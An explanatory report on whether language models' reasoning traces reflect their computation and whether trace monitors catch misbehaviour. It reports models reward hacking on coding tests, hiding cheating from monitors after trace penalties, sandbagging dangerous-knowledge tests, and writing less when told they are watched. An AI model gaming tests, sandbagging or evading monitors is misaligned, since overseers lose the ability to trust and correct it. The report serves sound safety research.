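Hint tests show whether a trace mentions an outside influence, but not whether the model needed the rest of the trace to reach its answer. For some problems, there is a theoretical reason to expect that the model has to write something down.

### Why some problems need written steps

Suppose five cards in a row are rearranged by following a list of instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last card to the front". The obvious way to find the final order is to apply the instructions one at a time, in order. A transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers whether the list has 10 instructions or 10,000. A longer list lets it do more computation in parallel, but no more steps in sequence.

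Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how far written steps can extend the range of problems a transformer can solve. Earlier work had shown that without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, though they may need to get wider as the input gets longer. Tracking the order of cards through an arbitrary list of rearrangements is probably outside TC⁰, and so is checking whether a chain of one-way links connects two points in a network. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, but complexity theorists generally believe it is.

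Suppose a model must track the order of some cards as it follows instructions to rearrange them. If it can write down the order after each instruction, it only has to make one small update at a time. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model can write.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A multiple of log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
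| A multiple of n | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cards |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which tightened an earlier bound by Merrill and Sabharwal. Their general result, for t(n) written steps, is:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

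The left half is the Turing machine result that Nwadike and colleagues cite. The right half limits the transformer to problems that an ordinary computer can solve using memory roughly proportional to t(n) + log n. A related bound puts the computer's running time at about t(n)² + n² steps, so a short trace can't replace an extremely long computation.

These proofs concern idealised transformers, and the positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The proofs also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any given model should fail on a long enough list of card instructions, but the theorems don't give the length at which it fails, and a large model may follow a short list without writing anything.

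The argument also depends on the model's design. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that run their layers repeatedly on their own internal state. Such a network could carry out a long serial computation without writing out the steps.

Even in a standard transformer, the written steps don't have to be readable to humans. The proofs typically use tokens to record the state and memory of a simulated machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A trained model could use any encoding it can decode.

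### Tokens that help without meaning anything

Some tokens help a model even though they carry no information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether it includes three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the columns of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

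The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between the question and the answer. Without the dots, it did much worse on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. Each dot gives the network an extra position to add one pair of strings, and a later layer can then check whether any sum matches a third string.

The dots are always the same, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They let the network do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. Dots can therefore help with 3SUM, but they shouldn't help a model follow an arbitrarily long list of card instructions.

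The model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. Training on solutions in which each step depended on an earlier one, as in most human reasoning, didn't work. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from such filler.

Larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) after questions to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek improved from 54% to about 72%. The gain was much smaller, from 21% to 24%, when DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add them.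 Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks.

To see what the network was doing at the dots, Brauer and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which takes the network's state at an intermediate layer and converts it into word probabilities using the step normally applied to the last layer. They found the recalled facts at the dots and the sum of those facts just before the answer.

They then tested whether the model used what it had stored at the dots. They ran pairs of questions that required recalling different facts but adding the same number, and copied the stored state from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the second run's most likely tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

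A reader could learn nothing from the dots, but an automated procedure that used only the internal states recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of examples. These tasks had clear intermediate values to look for, and it's less certain that the procedure would work on open-ended reasoning.

The same study found that when DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. When the model produced dots instead, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. The model therefore seems to work through the steps as it writes them, whereas with dots it seems to perform a wider version of a single pass.

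### Hints that a model can't use without writing

If a model needs its trace to do something, the trace should normally contain signs of it. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought, unless they get significant help. The same year, the AI evaluation group METR tested a similar idea by making hints harder to use.

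METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) begins with three of the hints Anthropic had used, including the professor's opinion. Every model tested could work out the suggested answer without writing out any reasoning, which supports the objection that ordinary hint tests are too easy to require it.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email explained that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. The researchers measured how often a model could work out each clue without a trace, and classed a clue as requiring a trace if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less without one. They attached the clues to maths questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The questions were not multiple choice and had whole-number answers, so a correct answer almost certainly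 came from the clue.

The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed a trace to use the clue. They found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been mislabeled.

This standard is looser than the one in most hint tests. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a trace passes even if the model falsely says it saw the numbers in a dream, as long as it then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models did not reliably do so, even with complex clues. This is what we would expect from the serial argument, because a model needs to write down the calculation but not its reason for choosing it.

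METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Detection was still 99% for clues that a model could use without writing out its reasoning. The experiment's design may have made detection easier, because the clue-using runs involved questions the model couldn't solve on its own, while the others involved questions it sometimes could. The lack of a successful derivation in a trace was therefore already a sign that the model had used a clue.

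The models also needed an unnatural prompt to use the clues reliably. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made models mention the clues more often than usual.

### Editing the trace

For an ordinary question, researchers don't know in advance whether the model needs its trace, but they can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tried cutting traces short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing the reasoning and replacing it with dots. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

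If a model gives the same answer after reading only the first half of its trace, it didn't need the second half to produce that answer. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model may not be relying on that step. Paraphrasing the trace tests whether the model depends on the exact wording, which could hide a code. Replacing the trace with dots tests whether the model benefits from extra computation alone.

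If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the trace, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have corrected it later, which would mean that it was reading the trace carefully. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edit may produce strange text that the model would never have written.

These tests also do poorly at judging individual traces. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human labels on four sets of questions. Results from the test that cuts the trace short agreed with the labels 72% of the time on algebra problems, but only 35% on logic problems. The labelers couldn't see the computation either, so their labels are also an imperfect measure.

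Editing a trace can also show that a model relies on it when a hint test misses this, as Zaman and Srivastava found by replacing traces with an ellipsis. Of the traces that the hint test marked unfaithful, other tests judged more than half faithful in some models.

Adding a thought gives a clearer result than deleting one, because the researcher knows which way the answer should move. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the normal answers. They then inserted a sentence into the trace in which the model told itself to leave him out. One version gave a mild reason, that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name, and another gave an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model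 hated humans.

Across 50 such questions, the inserted thoughts had a large effect.

| Model | Still named the expected item: mild reason | Still named the expected item: extreme reason | Later gave the inserted reason: mild | Later gave the inserted reason: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

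The last two columns come from a follow-up question, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?", adapted to each case. The models usually gave a different reason, for example that Einstein would overshadow other scientists. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

The low disclosure rates for mild reasons are less certain than they look. According to the method section, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the expected item was missing, but the results cover all 30,000 samples with an inserted thought. R1 still named the item in 44% of the cases with a mild reason, where there was no omission to explain. If R1's 35.3% disclosure rate includes those cases, it may have disclosed the reason in up to 63% of the cases where it left the item out. The same correction would leave the rates for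 extreme reasons below 20% for all three models.

The experiment shows that text in a trace can change an answer. But the inserted text was a direct order to leave something out, and models may rely less on their own ordinary reasoning. The follow-up answers were written after the trace, so their inaccuracy isn't evidence that the trace was unfaithful. In this case, the trace contained the real reason Einstein was missing, which the later explanation usually left out.

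### Which steps matter

Instead of editing a trace, Du and colleagues measured how each step changed the chance of the final answer. They stopped the model before a step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same after the step. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

advantage = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

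In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first sentence was about the problem setup and didn't change the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look so alike that a reader couldn't tell from the wording that only the second affected the answer.

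Steps with a clear effect were rare. In the traces of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by a lasting 10 percentage points or more. Language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. The best model without special training reached only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with right ones.

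A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Suppose a model computing 17 × 24 always begins by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and always gets the right answer. Its chance of being right is 100% both before and after this step, so the step's advantage is zero. But if someone changed 340 to 350 and the model didn't notice, the answer would be wrong. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression and treat it as a feature of their measure. The measure finds steps where the outcome was still uncertain, which aren't always the steps the answer depends on.

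Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B had a high chance of a correct answer throughout 61% of its traces with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They infer that with thinking mode on, the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it begins its response. But the chance at the start already takes into account everything the model would go on to write, so a high value means that the model usually solves the problem with a full trace, not that it could do so without one.

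The measure is more informative about hints. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's normal responses contained at least one step with a clear effect on the answer. When the researchers added a hint suggesting the answer, only 15% did. The hint largely determined the answer before the trace began, and what the model wrote afterwards, including any mention of the hint, made little difference.

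### Answers that settle before the trace ends

Other researchers have compared the trace with the network's internal activity while the model writes. The most detailed method is the attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active internal features and the possible next tokens. A connection from feature s to node t has the weight

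weight = activation of s × influence of s on t

A feature with an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.3 therefore contributes 0.6 to the node it connects to.

The model's later explanation didn't match its method, but the sum was easy enough to do in a single pass, without written steps. The study doesn't show what happens when a calculation is too long to do that way. Each graph also describes a simplified copy of the network and covers only one next-token prediction, so a trace of thousands of tokens would require thousands of graphs.

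It takes less work to track only the final answer throughout the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using three methods.

- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted which of four options the model would finally choose.
- In *forced answering*, the researchers cut the trace short and made the model choose an option straight away.
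- Another language model read the trace so far and named the option the model had settled on, or replied that the text didn't show one.

On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the model reading the text could do so only later. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The difference between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind its internal activity on the hard questions too.

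In one trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times. From before the first word, the probe had predicted R1's final choice with over 90% confidence. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided.

They also found that some signs of doubt were real. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. After adjusting for length, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common in those traces as in the others. But they found no consistent pattern in whether the written change of mind came before or after the internal one.

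A probe can correctly predict a model's final answer before the model has decided on it. After reading a question, the network may represent a fact that points to option B before it has compared B with the other options. A probe trained on thousands of examples to predict final choices from internal patterns may predict B at this stage.

Forced answering avoids part of this problem because the model itself gives the answer. But a model that answers correctly when interrupted may be guessing, and may still need the rest of the trace to check the guess.

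In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe became about 90% confident in an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 corrected its reasoning to account for the version number, and the probe's prediction changed too. Someone who treated the answer as settled at 90% would have dismissed the part of the trace that corrected it.

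The early signal can still be used to shorten the reasoning. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut the tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting these answers right, whether or not the answer was already fixed before R1 wrote it.

### The study of nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in nine smaller models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used a logit lens to check whether the network gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and they checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

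The researchers classified the disagreements between the checks by type. In 58% of them, the model kept writing but the probability of the answer barely changed. The researchers call this a *confabulated step* and interpret it as text written after the model has settled on an answer.

The 61.9% figure is difficult to interpret for two reasons. First, the logit lens tracked the correct answer, not the answer the model eventually gave. If a model settled on a wrong answer early, this measure wouldn't detect it. Second, the text check looked for the answer's wording anywhere in the trace so far. On a multiple-choice question, a model may mention the correct option while listing the possibilities, long before it chooses one.

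Li, Yang and colleagues report that the model's answer never changed during a confabulated step and that 90.1% of these steps had almost no effect on the answer's probability. This part of the supporting evidence follows from the definition, because they selected the steps for barely changing that probability.

The study's edits to the traces provide better evidence. Replacing the text of confabulated steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace off at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The cutting test alone can't show that confabulated steps are useless, because they may come later in the trace, after the model has done more of its reasoning. Together, though, the two tests suggest that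 the answer didn't depend on many of them.

In a third test, researchers tried to show that the internal answer signal caused the output. They removed the direction associated with the answer's token from the network's state. In one case this changed whether the model was right in 55% of examples, but that case had only 20 examples and showed the strongest effect among several settings. Removing the signal that makes a model write a word would make that word harder to produce whether the model had chosen it early or at the last moment. Copying a stored value into another run, as Brauer and colleagues did, is a more convincing test because researchers can predict which new answer should appear.

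A result from Li, Yang and colleagues seems to contradict METR's. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the two checks agreed less often where writing a trace improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). They suggest that traces may be least informative about how an answer formed where models benefit from them most. But the correlation depended heavily on one planning benchmark, ProsQA, and the relationship was not significant in a second test that compared only rankings.

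The two studies also measured different things. METR checked whether the steps needed to use a clue appeared anywhere in the trace, while Li, Yang and colleagues checked whether the answer appeared in the text at the same time as inside the network. A model could write down every step and still fail the second test if it reached the answer internally a few sentences before stating it.

### Detectors that use internal activity

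Probes and logit lenses show when an answer becomes detectable, but not whether a particular trace can be trusted. Two detectors from 2026 assess this by combining the trace with the model's internal activity.

Shen and colleagues built their detector around attribution graphs. To avoid tracing every token, it selects a few in each sentence where the model's prediction was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It draws an attribution graph for those tokens and compresses the graph into a list of numbers. It then compares the sequence of compressed graphs with a second representation taken from the model's internal state as it processed each sentence. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

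On four sets of questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the detector matched human labels 69% to 78% of the time. It did better than a language model that judged only the text, which scored 53% to 74%. The paper's two results tables swap the detector's scores for algebra and biology, but this hardly affects the range.

These figures are less impressive because people labelled 77% of the algebra traces in the full benchmark faithful. A detector that always answered "faithful" would be right 77% of the time on those traces. The full benchmark includes traces from three other models, so that share may differ for Llama's traces alone. The detector's scores for finding unfaithful traces also show that it does more than repeat the most common label.

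The labels are a more serious limitation, because people assigned them by reading the traces and looking for signs of unfaithfulness, such as an answer that didn't follow from the reasoning. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict what a careful reader would call unfaithful. Even if it uses the model's internal activity to do so, its accuracy doesn't show that it detects real mismatches between the text and the computation.

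*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked the model's internal activity through the whole trace. The method estimates which words each internal state makes the model more likely to produce later, and compares these words across layers and across five stages of the trace. A simple classifier then labels the trace faithful or unfaithful. The method scored about 0.74 on average over five datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

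Four of the datasets used the same human labels as Shen and colleagues' benchmark. The fifth, BonaFide, contained traces from hint tests, labelled largely by whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The detector scored highest on BonaFide (0.85 and 0.88), but the task was closer to spotting traces that didn't acknowledge the hint than to checking how the model reached its answer.

Wang and colleagues also usually measured the internal activity of a different model from the one that wrote the trace. They fed each question and finished trace into Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B and recorded that model's internal activity. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the traces in the four sets with human labels, so any signal in its activity came from the question, the trace and what Qwen had learned in its own training. The detector may help pick out suspicious traces, but it compares each trace with how another model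 processes it, not with the computation that produced it.

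## Can reading the trace catch misbehaviour, and is that changing?

Even an unfaithful trace can contain enough evidence for a company to notice misbehaviour, and in 2025 traces often did. In 2026, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

### How a monitor reads a trace

A *monitor* is an automated system that checks a model's work for misbehaviour. It is usually a second language model prompted to look for specific problems, such as signs that a programming assistant has skipped the tests it was supposed to pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely.

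OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares three kinds of monitor that differ in what information they have access to.

- A *trace-only* monitor sees the prompt and the trace.
- An *action-only* monitor sees the prompt, the model's use of tools, the results and the final output.
- A *full-context* monitor sees the trace and the actions.

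A monitor that checks only actions can catch a model deleting a customer's database. But if a model gives wrong answers on a safety test, they could be deliberate or honest mistakes, and the trace may show which.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, call a trace faithful *with respect to* a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. This definition suits monitoring because a trace that includes the line "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests" may leave out nearly everything about how the model understood the code and still contain what a monitor needs to detect the cheating.

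A monitor can be useful with even less evidence. If a vague remark in a trace raises the estimated probability that the model cheated from 1% to 30%, the remark doesn't prove cheating, but someone should look at the code.

The monitor also has to be able to interpret the trace. A monitor that reads only English will fail on a French trace, even a complete one. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitor's success shows the information was present and legible, but its failure could mean either that the information was missing or that the monitor couldn't interpret it.

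Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal misbehaviour in its trace. The first is necessity, because a transformer has to write down intermediate results when a task needs a long series of steps. The second is propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. Monitoring that relies on propensity is less secure, because training or a change in the prompt could weaken the tendency without making the model less capable.

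Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the trace may not reveal misbehaviour. METR's results with difficult clues show that a model may have to write down a calculation but not the reason for it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace might contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task. They think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but they consider the question open. So although an incriminating trace is good evidence of misbehaviour, a clean trace is much weaker evidence of its absence.

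### Catching a model that cheats on tests

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored one of the company's most advanced models, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, during training. Its tasks were to change a codebase so that a set of automatic tests passed, and it earned a reward when they did.

The model found ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Two of these spread to nearly all the training tasks. In one, the model made the program exit before all the tests had run, and in the other, it made the program skip tests. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older and less capable model, a simple prompt to look for such cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the model's actions, and the other also saw the trace.

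The two tricks left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and grade the monitors against the results. *Recall* is the share of the cases found by the search that a monitor caught. *Precision* is the share of a monitor's alerts that the search confirmed.

| | Actions only | Actions and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
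| Recall, both | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both | 81% | 77% |

Adding the trace cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. Precision was slightly lower, probably because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating but the text search confirmed only these two kinds, so a correct alert about a third kind would count as a false alarm.

The monitor also found rarer tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as recovering the reference solution from files the engineers had failed to remove. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could make a verification function always return "true".

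The 95% figure applies to two simple tricks the researchers already knew about. They didn't have a list of every case of cheating, so they couldn't calculate recall for other tricks. They noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, but the monitor flagged the skipped tests first. The clearest result is the comparison between the two monitors, since both used the same model and were given the same cases.

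GPT-4o could also monitor a model that was better at programming, which is encouraging. A monitor may not need to understand clever code if the trace plainly describes what the code is meant to do, but it loses that advantage if the trace no longer includes the description.

### What happened when training penalised the trace

If a monitor can detect cheating, developers could also use it in training and withhold the reward whenever it raises an alert. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on similar programming tasks. They let the model edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. In this experiment, the monitor saw only the trace.

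Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on. It also became very open about cheating, and the monitor's recall rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then trained another copy of the model, which earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the trace.

This second model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall on those cases fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considered a few ways to fix the code and which files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass.

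The reward rule explains why this could happen.

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty removed the reward for open cheating, but cheating that the trace didn't mention still earned as much reward as honest work. Training then favoured honest work or unmentioned cheating, whichever the model could produce more easily. The model didn't need a plan to deceive, because attempts that happened to leave the cheating out of the trace earned more reward than those that mentioned it, and so became more common. Baker and colleagues describe the model as hiding its intent, but either way the monitor can't see the cheating in those traces.

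Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised model and cheated no more often. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also let the unpenalised model try each problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. In this comparison, the penalised model's rate of cheating that the monitor accepted began to climb about a quarter of the way through training, while the unpenalised model's rate stayed low.

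A developer could in principle stop training just before that point. But Baker and colleagues could see the change only because they had built tasks where they could detect cheating without the trace. On ordinary tasks, a developer might see fewer alerts and conclude that the model had become honest.

The experiment shows that a penalty on traces can remove the evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating, but it doesn't show that such a penalty defeats every monitor. The cheating was simple enough to do without writing about it, and a more complicated scheme would probably be harder to leave out of the trace. A monitor that also saw the actions might have noticed the edited test.

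Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or a higher running cost, if they avoid optimising the trace directly.

### Pressure that nobody intended

Even when developers try to leave the trace alone, training can affect it indirectly. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look inoffensive may also change the trace. If people rate answers after seeing the traces, their ratings may reflect what was in the traces. Even fixing the loopholes that a monitor finds could affect the trace over many training runs, because the model can still exploit the loopholes the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues used their monitor's alerts to fix loopholes and saw no sign of this effect.

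A developer can also apply pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' traces during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, broadly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

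That is compatible with the experiment on cheating. Baker and colleagues strongly penalised the very evidence they wanted to find, and the accidental grading may have been weaker or less closely related to misbehaviour. Nobody yet knows how much training pressure a trace can withstand and still reveal misbehaviour, and Korbak and colleagues list this among the main open research questions.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

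Baker and colleagues tested their monitor on a model that cheated constantly. A company monitoring ordinary use faces a different problem, because nearly all the traces involve no misbehaviour.

Suppose that 1,000 traces in a million contain misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, or 10,890 in total, so only about one alert in 12 is real. In general:

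share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is the monitor's recall, f is the share of innocent traces it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all traces that contain misbehaviour. If half the traces contained misbehaviour, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. Precision measured on a test where misbehaviour is common is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in ordinary use.

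Whether 10,890 alerts are too many depends on how they are handled. A person who spends five minutes on each would need about 900 hours, while software that asks the model to try again would have it repeat about 1% of its work. Korbak and colleagues point out that this kind of resampling can make a monitor useful even when it raises many false alarms.

A company can also pass the alerts to a second, more careful monitor. If that monitor keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 810 true and about 500 false alerts remain, so most are now real. But the second monitor misses another 90 cases, on top of the 100 the first one missed. These figures also depend on the second monitor recognising the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both are similar models reading the same text.

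OpenAI uses several layers of this kind. Its production system assigns each problem a priority and alerts the security team immediately only for the highest. When researchers instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in tests, a sensitive full-context monitor built for the test caught almost every successful attempt. But the production system did not always give Astra's attempts the highest priority, so the response might have been slower.

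### Measuring monitorability

Korbak and colleagues were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and many other organisations, but gave their own views. They called monitorability a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure it, publish the results and take them into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model.

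They thought some kinds of training on the reasoning itself might make a model behave much better, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability to get that improvement.

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published a test suite for making these measurements. As OpenAI describes it, one model carries out a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with an independent grade. The suite has three types of test.

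- In an *intervention* test, the researchers change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a *process* test, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

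The intervention tests resemble hint tests, but they check whether a monitor can detect the influence rather than whether the trace explicitly mentions it. A monitor could pass by noticing that the reasoning changed direction suspiciously after the hint.

In its simplest form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89, even though 11 of its 12 alerts would be false. The score is useful for comparing models, but companies can't use it to estimate how many alerts they will have to deal with.

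Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did much better with traces than with actions alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a method that requires fewer resources. A language model grades how easily a reader can follow the trace (legibility) and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains (coverage). A model can score well on both and still leave out a hint, so these grades can't replace tests in which the researchers know what the monitor should find.

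### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. On Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor given only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. A monitor given the full context also did worse at most lengths, but one given only the actions did better.

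Most of the drop came from shorter traces. Astra often wrote little or nothing before acting, which left the monitor with less evidence. On several tests, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length. The drop still matters in practice because, at the same medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

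Two tests still showed a gap with longer traces. In one, a patient's opinion about a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Hint tests had found the same pattern in earlier models. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so on that test a monitor that read only the answers did better.

On one sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but the action-only monitor caught Astra more often because Astra concealed them less skilfully. OpenAI doesn't count this improvement in the score as a sign that Astra was more honest.

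The company also tested Astra after giving it a reason to avoid detection. In most of these tests, the researchers first instructed the model to misbehave. When they merely told Astra that its trace was being monitored, it wrote less, and the trace-only monitor caught fewer of its successful attacks. A full-context monitor caught all of the successful attacks.

The results were worse for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a model that sandbagged could appear safer than it was. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The trace-only monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

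Even with full context, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate errors by either model, because a wrong answer doesn't look like an attack. OpenAI concluded that it would be unlikely to reliably catch the model sandbagging covertly.

One test gave a more reassuring result. The researchers asked each model to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming job. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it presumably couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Neither model could solve the problems without the monitor noticing. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide reasoning this long in ordinary text, and that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no trace.

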